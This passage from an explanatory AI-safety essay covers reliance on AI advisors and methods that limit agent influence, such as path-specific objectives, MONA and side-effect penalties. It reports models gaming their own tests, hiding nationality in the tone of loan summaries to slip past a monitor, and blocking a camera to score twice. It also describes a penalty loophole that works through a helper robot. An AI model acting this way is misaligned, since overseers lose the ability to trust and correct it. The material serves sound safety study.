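The advisor's incentive depends on the assumption that approval rises with reliance. If α were zero, cultivating would never benefit the advisor. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for this assumption. The study looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by making a moral decision for them. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The pattern reversed when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that did not reflect their own values, such as sending a message it had written and then regretting it. Users may like deferring to an advisor until they see a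 bad result.

This does not show that the same person rates the same answer more highly as they come to rely on its source, which is the effect α measures. Training may also teach a model only part of what users prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind developers use in training, which had learned to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its scores neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged answers that could disempower the user.

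The meaning of γ is a further difficulty. Oberman links it to an assistant's memory, the length of the relationship and how long the system is in use. But as with recommenders, a long relationship gives an advisor an incentive to cultivate reliance only if training rewards long-run results, by design or by accident. A chatbot trained on single replies does not start planning for next year's approval just because someone uses it for a year. Reliance could still grow without that incentive, because the advice is good.

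### Does reliance grow with use?

Recent experiments have found small increases in some measures of reliance over days or weeks. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. People's willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and they also came to feel closer to it and see it as more competent. Participants whose model had access to personal information about them were no more likely than the rest to accept impossible suggestions in a final test. Every participant talked to an AI, so the increases could have come from something other than the conversations, such as answering the same questions five times.

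In a longer experiment, people became more attached to an assistant, but their self-reported dependency did not measurably increase. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes this group of 89 people, who used the assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks in 2024, mostly to talk about personal and emotional matters. A slight rise in dependency could go undetected in a group this small, and people like Oberman's driver may not notice how much they rely on something until it is unavailable.

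Using an AI can also change how people see the alternatives. In experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, though the researchers asked about this choice immediately afterwards. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the claim in its title on research that included a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. If other sources of advice become less appealing, reliance may fade more slowly. Surveys are harder to interpret. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults who depend on chatbots use them more often, but frequent use could be a cause or a result of dependence.

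Records of ordinary use cover longer periods. Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of problem in 1.5 million conversations. The most common at the severe level was the potential for distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where it was most common. The researchers could not determine why. Users may have come to trust Claude more or become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

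Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about a restriction. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A safety test of the default settings would therefore have checked a limit that many users later removed.

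The experienced users had not stopped supervising, though. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be better supervision for a long task whose steps can be undone, but stepping in afterward is too late for an action that can't be. The comparison leaves out people who stopped using the product before their 750th session, who may have trusted it less.

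Together these studies give some reason to think that people become more willing to take an assistant's advice and let it act unchecked. None of them measured what share of the same people's behaviour followed an assistant's advice over many months, so we don't know whether ε would level off at 5% or 90%. A developer would need to know this to decide whether a cap was worth its drawbacks. Caps also limit good advice, and resets remove memories that make an assistant useful.

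### When restrictions are enough

An imperfect restriction can still prevent harm. Every agent has limited ability, and ruling out the easiest way to cause harm leaves only harder ones. With enough restrictions, even the easiest remaining plan may be too difficult. Restrictions are working if each new loophole is much harder to use than the last, even though critics often describe another loophole after someone closes the first.

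Suppose a harmful plan has five steps. If an agent with the right tools completes each step 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 59% of the time. If the agent can only send text, and each step depends on a person who cooperates half the time, the plan succeeds 3% of the time. Such limits also mattered in the AI Village, where the agents had no phone or money and never managed to book a venue.

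Many agents already work under restrictions. Anthropic sampled about a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these judgments from limited information, and some of the actions may have been tests. But if most mistakes can be undone, a restriction that occasionally fails is still useful.

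This is a good argument for restricting agents of limited ability, particularly to prevent harm that an agent would have to plan itself. But a plan that is too hard for one model may be manageable for its successor, so developers need to retest the same restrictions with each new model.

The argument is weaker when influence grows without a plan. Oberman's advisor needs only two kinds of message, and Williams and colleagues' small model learned from ratings alone which users it could influence. A driver may follow a navigation system onto a closed road even though the system cannot plan anything against the driver. Users can also get around an agent's restrictions, by running a program it cannot run or turning off its requests for approval. A test before release can show fairly well what a weak agent can do by itself, but developers have to keep measuring to find out what people will do for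 it after a year of use.

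## What can limit influence besides a list of allowed actions?

Besides restricting an agent's tools, developers can limit its influence by changing what it gains from having an effect or by penalizing it for having one. Suppose a shop doesn't want its salespeople to frighten customers into buying extra insurance. It can restrict what they do by giving them a fixed script. It can pay them a salary instead of commission, so that frightening a customer earns them nothing. Or it can keep the commission and fine them for every complaint. With a salary or fines, the salespeople can still frighten customers but have less reason to. Designers can make similar changes to the way they calculate rewards when training an AI system that learns from them.

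### Finding an incentive in a diagram

A designer who wants to remove an incentive first has to find it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams. Each point in such a diagram is a variable, and each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Some points stand for the agent's decisions and others for its objective. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a reader and tries to get as many clicks as possible:

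posts → clicks

posts → later opinions → clicks

original opinions → later opinions

An agent has a control incentive over a variable when, if it could choose its effect on that variable separately from everything else its decision affects, the choice would make a difference to its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the objective.

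The reader's later opinions lie on a path like this, but their original opinions don't, because no post can change what they thought before reading it. A decision can also affect a variable that has no effect on the objective. If the posts keep people up at night but tiredness doesn't affect their clicks, the system may make them lose sleep without having any incentive to do so.

There can be an incentive only when there is a path, and then it depends on the numbers. Suppose a calm post gets 0.5 clicks on average today and leaves the reader's opinions unchanged, while an angry post gets only 0.3 but makes those opinions more extreme. Tomorrow, the best available post will get 0.5 clicks from an unchanged reader and 0.9 from a more extreme one.

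| Post shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total | Total if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Angry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A system that maximizes clicks over both days shows the angry post. If extreme readers clicked only 0.6 times tomorrow, the calm post would win. The diagram would look the same in both cases, so the test can't measure how strong an incentive is.

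Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the reader's original opinions, as in the last column. No path then leads through the reader's later opinions to the objective. But the prediction has to be about the original reader, because a model trained on people who had already read a week of angry posts would include the change that the designers wanted to leave out.

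The same test applies to systems that only answer questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses such a system's incentive to influence the world with its answers instead of only predicting it. For example, a system that forecasts next week's share price can be right because it predicts well or because investors read the forecast and act on it. If nobody sees the forecast until the week is over, it can't affect the price that week.

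A diagram gives reliable results only if its arrows are correct. A team that leaves out the arrow from a chatbot's text to its user will find no incentive to influence the user, even if one exists. Everitt and colleagues also note that causal relationships that change over time, such as a person's reliance on an advisor, are hard to represent in these diagrams.

### Removing the incentive but not the ability

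Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the redesigned recommender into a general method. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants from it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method scores an action a by

E[U(a, Z₀)],

where U is the total reward and Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action instead. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing the delicate part.

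In the simplest test of a path-specific objective, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person will stay there whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

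If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short route. It responds to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them. An agent trained to keep the person's position constant might try to stop them from moving.

The method protects less well against harm that happens as a by-product. Suppose the angry post in the table above got 0.6 clicks today instead of 0.3. If the scoring assumes the reader's opinions follow their original course, the angry post would score 1.1 and the calm post 1.0. The system would show the angry post because people wanted to click on it, and the reader's opinions would still become more extreme.

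Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The method slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random.

The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is what they call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a website that makes users type out the name of a project before deleting it. The extra step prevents accidental deletions but does nothing against someone who wants to delete the project. A path-specific objective suits systems like this, where accidents are unlikely and the main danger is deliberate harm.

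Designers also have to estimate how people would have changed without the system's influence. Experiments generally can't reveal this for effects that take more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must decide, too, which parts of a person's life are delicate, which is partly an ethical choice.

### Approving one step at a time

Another approach is to train an agent to care only about its next step and let an overseer do the planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

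reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + approval now.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

The fixed arm with its bell shows why this can work. A short-sighted arm would not ring the bell on its own, but an overseer who knows about the helper can approve of each ring, and the arm then learns to fetch the object. The arm has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, even if that plan would bring more reward in the end. In the diagrams, the agent has no control incentive over any state or reward after the current step.

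Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google language model. In the first of two tasks, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether each was correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

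After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It got lower scores during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each step was scored the same way for both models, but ordinary training also gave credit for choosing easy tests when the program later passed them.

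In the second task, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. It earned 1 point for each decision that matched the label in the data and lost 1 for each that didn't. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while whether the applicant earned more than they spent predicted it 70% of the time. Without nationality, the best possible average was therefore

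0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality almost never found any. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, by describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

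In these deliberately simple two-step tasks, a language model learned to set up its own later success in ways a monitor missed, and shortening the horizon prevented this. The monitor may not have caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone, probably because earlier training had already taught it not to mention nationality openly.

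### What the overseer has to supply

MONA's protection depends on where approval comes from. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also tried giving each summary to a fixed copy of a model and basing approval on how well that copy's decision turned out. The summaries began to convey nationality again, because a biased summary led the fixed model to better-scoring decisions. An overseer who consults a very accurate forecaster could have the same problem, because the forecaster might predict that a summary will lead to a high score without explaining why.

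A good overseer is also hard to build. A third setting is a small grid world where a camera watches a hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in two. Heath (*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, 2026) reports results from the original researchers' released data and from new runs with an overseer that had to learn what to approve of.

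| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a program that could already do the task. With learned approval, the agent didn't cheat, but it rarely succeeded. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has learned almost nothing won't have learned to cheat.

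Even when the overseer is good, a MONA agent gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognize. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each new position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But because MONA gives up some good plans, in 2025 they advised developers not to use it for the systems of the time.

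MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that only works on its own tests. Flattery can work in one step too, as it did for Williams and colleagues' chatbot, so a shorter horizon would not prevent it. The agent still has an incentive to make its action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Charging an agent for side effects

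A designer can leave an agent's goal and horizon alone and subtract a penalty for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a total reward of

r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₂).

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state the agent's action leads to, s₂ is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far apart they are. A larger β makes the agent more cautious. A penalty can be more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions. With a suitable β, an agent told to make an omelette will break eggs because the reward outweighs the penalty, but an agent told to cross the room will walk around a vase rather than take a shortcut that breaks it.

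A simple choice of d asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. This fails once the agent has done something irreversible, because the penalty is then at its maximum and further damage is free. Relative reachability asks instead how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it always can. With a discount, R also falls as the journey gets longer. The penalty is

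d(s₁; s₂) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s₂; y) − R(s₁; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, and nobody can mend them. If we ignore where the agent is, the room has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. All eight are reachable while the vases are whole, four after one breaks, two after a second breaks, and one after the third.

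| Vases broken | Penalty for losing the way back | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |

Relative reachability charges for every vase, though each one adds half as much as the one before.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Turner and colleagues proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Designers give the agent a list of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could collect under extra goal i after taking action a, and let a₀ be doing nothing. In the version that Overman and Bayati (2026) describe in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent maximizes

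R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the sum at the end puts the penalty on a sensible scale.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 10 points on an extra goal. Breaking a tool would reduce this to 6, and picking up a master key would raise it to 14. AUP penalizes both actions equally because each changes the score by 4. A penalty that counted only losses would ignore the key, which matters more than the broken tool if the concern is that an agent will acquire influence.

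The extra goals do not have to resemble what people care about. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AUP made agents cautious but still effective in grid worlds even when the designers generated the extra goals at random. AUP also compared well with a method based on reachability in those grid worlds.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds.

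The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't get back to the starting state and is penalized. To avoid the penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt.

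The baseline can instead be what would have happened if the agent had never done anything. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent leaves it alone. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it and collecting the reward.

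The baseline that worked best compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. The comparison has to simulate both options into the future because some effects are delayed. For example, putting a vase on a belt looks harmless until the vase reaches the end. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or AUP's measure avoided the bad behaviour in all of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds. The researchers don't claim to have found every bad incentive, and tests in worlds this small can only show that a method passes some basic checks.

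### Reach gained through another agent

Penalties like these measure what the agent itself can do, so an agent that works through others could get around them. Relative reachability doesn't penalize an agent for gaining an obedient helper. It may even reward this, because if the helper can mend vases, breaking a vase is no longer irreversible.

AUP does penalize an agent for gaining an obedient helper. If the agent could score 10 points on an extra goal by itself and 50 with the helper, the change is 40. But suppose the agent switches on a robot that pursues the agent's main goal and takes no further orders. The robot also hinders the agent just enough that the agent can still score exactly 10 on every extra goal. The penalty is then zero, although the two machines together can do far more than the agent could before. Comparing each later action with doing nothing wouldn't help, because the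 robot would already be running either way.

One reply is to count the helper as part of the agent and measure what the two can do together. The designer then needs a rule for what counts as a helper. It is easy to classify a robot that the agent built but harder to classify a person who usually takes the agent's advice, so the designer again faces the problem of where an agent ends.

Another reply is to add the agent's main goal to the list of goals the penalty covers. If the robot is pursuing that goal, the agent can expect a high score even if it does nothing more, so switching the robot on changes the value for that goal and triggers the penalty. But ordinary progress on the task can also raise this value, so the penalty would discourage the agent from doing its task.

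A designer could also measure what people can still achieve, instead of the agent's reach. Oberman, for example, measures the value a person can guarantee no matter what their advisor says. This approach detects a loss of human control whether the agent, a robot or another person causes it. But it requires a model of what people can do and want, which is much harder to build than a grid world.

### Side effects of language-model agents

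Unwanted side effects are common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something it had no permission to do, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. This happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only whether a task is finished would miss many cases. Ambiguous requests had the highest rate, at 38.8%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for similar problems, such as deleting unrelated files while completing a harmless task.

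These benchmarks measure side effects and don't test a penalty, but they suggest why a penalty based on reach may not be enough. An email to the wrong colleague can be a serious mistake even though it barely changes what the agent can do next.

Overman and Bayati tested a penalty modelled on AUP with language models. They kept its form but replaced the values of extra goals with scores from several smaller models that acted as overseers:

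penalty = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here qᵢ is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default. Their system adjusts λ as it runs. If the target is an average of 0.15 avoidable violations per step, then with their settings λ rises by 0.085 after a step with one such violation and falls by 0.015 after a step with none. λ therefore settles where these violations average about 0.15 per step.

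In a text adventure game that offers moral choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty.

| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0.0% | 35.0 |

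The agent could avoid about four in ten violations without losing any reward, but avoiding most of the rest meant giving up a lot of it. This is good evidence that a penalty of this form can steer a language model. However, the penalty depends on what the overseers notice and not on how much the agent could achieve, so the result doesn't test AUP's central idea. An action that gave the agent more influence would go unpenalized if every overseer scored it like the default. The method also controls an average rate, so Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for preventing rare disasters.

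### How the methods compare

| Method | Does it cover effects through people? | Does it hold over long horizons? | What useful behaviour does it give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Removes the incentive to change whatever designers mark as delicate, but not side effects | Yes, if designers can estimate how people would have changed anyway | Gains that depend on changing people, including changes they would welcome |
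| MONA | Removes the incentive to change people for later gain, but not to impress the overseer now | Yes, if approval doesn't depend on results | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Relative reachability | Only if the model of the world includes people, and it ignores influence gained | Charges for each step separately | Irreversible actions worth less than their penalty |
| AUP | Only if the model includes people, but it also charges for influence gained | Charges for each step separately | The same, plus useful gains in ability |

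Penalizing each step separately is a weak limit on influence that grows slowly. If every step brings a reward of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.01, an agent will take a thousand of them, however large the total change becomes.

Oberman's advisor shows how the methods differ. It could send messages that lowered its approval by 0.1 but made the user rely on it more, which benefited it later. Under MONA, it would have no reason to send them unless the overseer approved of them. Under a path-specific objective that treats reliance as delicate, the later benefit would not count, so sending them would only lower its approval. Under AUP, whether it sent them would depend on the size of the penalty. At a discount rate of 0.99, the first such message brings a later benefit of 0.99 and loses 0.1 in approval, so the penalty would have to be more than 0.89 to stop it. A penalty that large might also stop the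 advisor from giving good advice, because good advice makes people rely on it too.

Unlike a cap on reliance, these methods don't limit the influence itself. People may come to depend on an advisor because it is helpful, and neither a path-specific objective nor MONA will prevent that.

Developers build these methods into training, so users can't turn them off as easily as they can turn off requests for approval. But users can supply a long-run goal that training left out. A shop could take a model trained with MONA, show it how many replies each of its posts received and tell it to get more. The model might then settle on writing angry posts, as the agent in the earlier example did.
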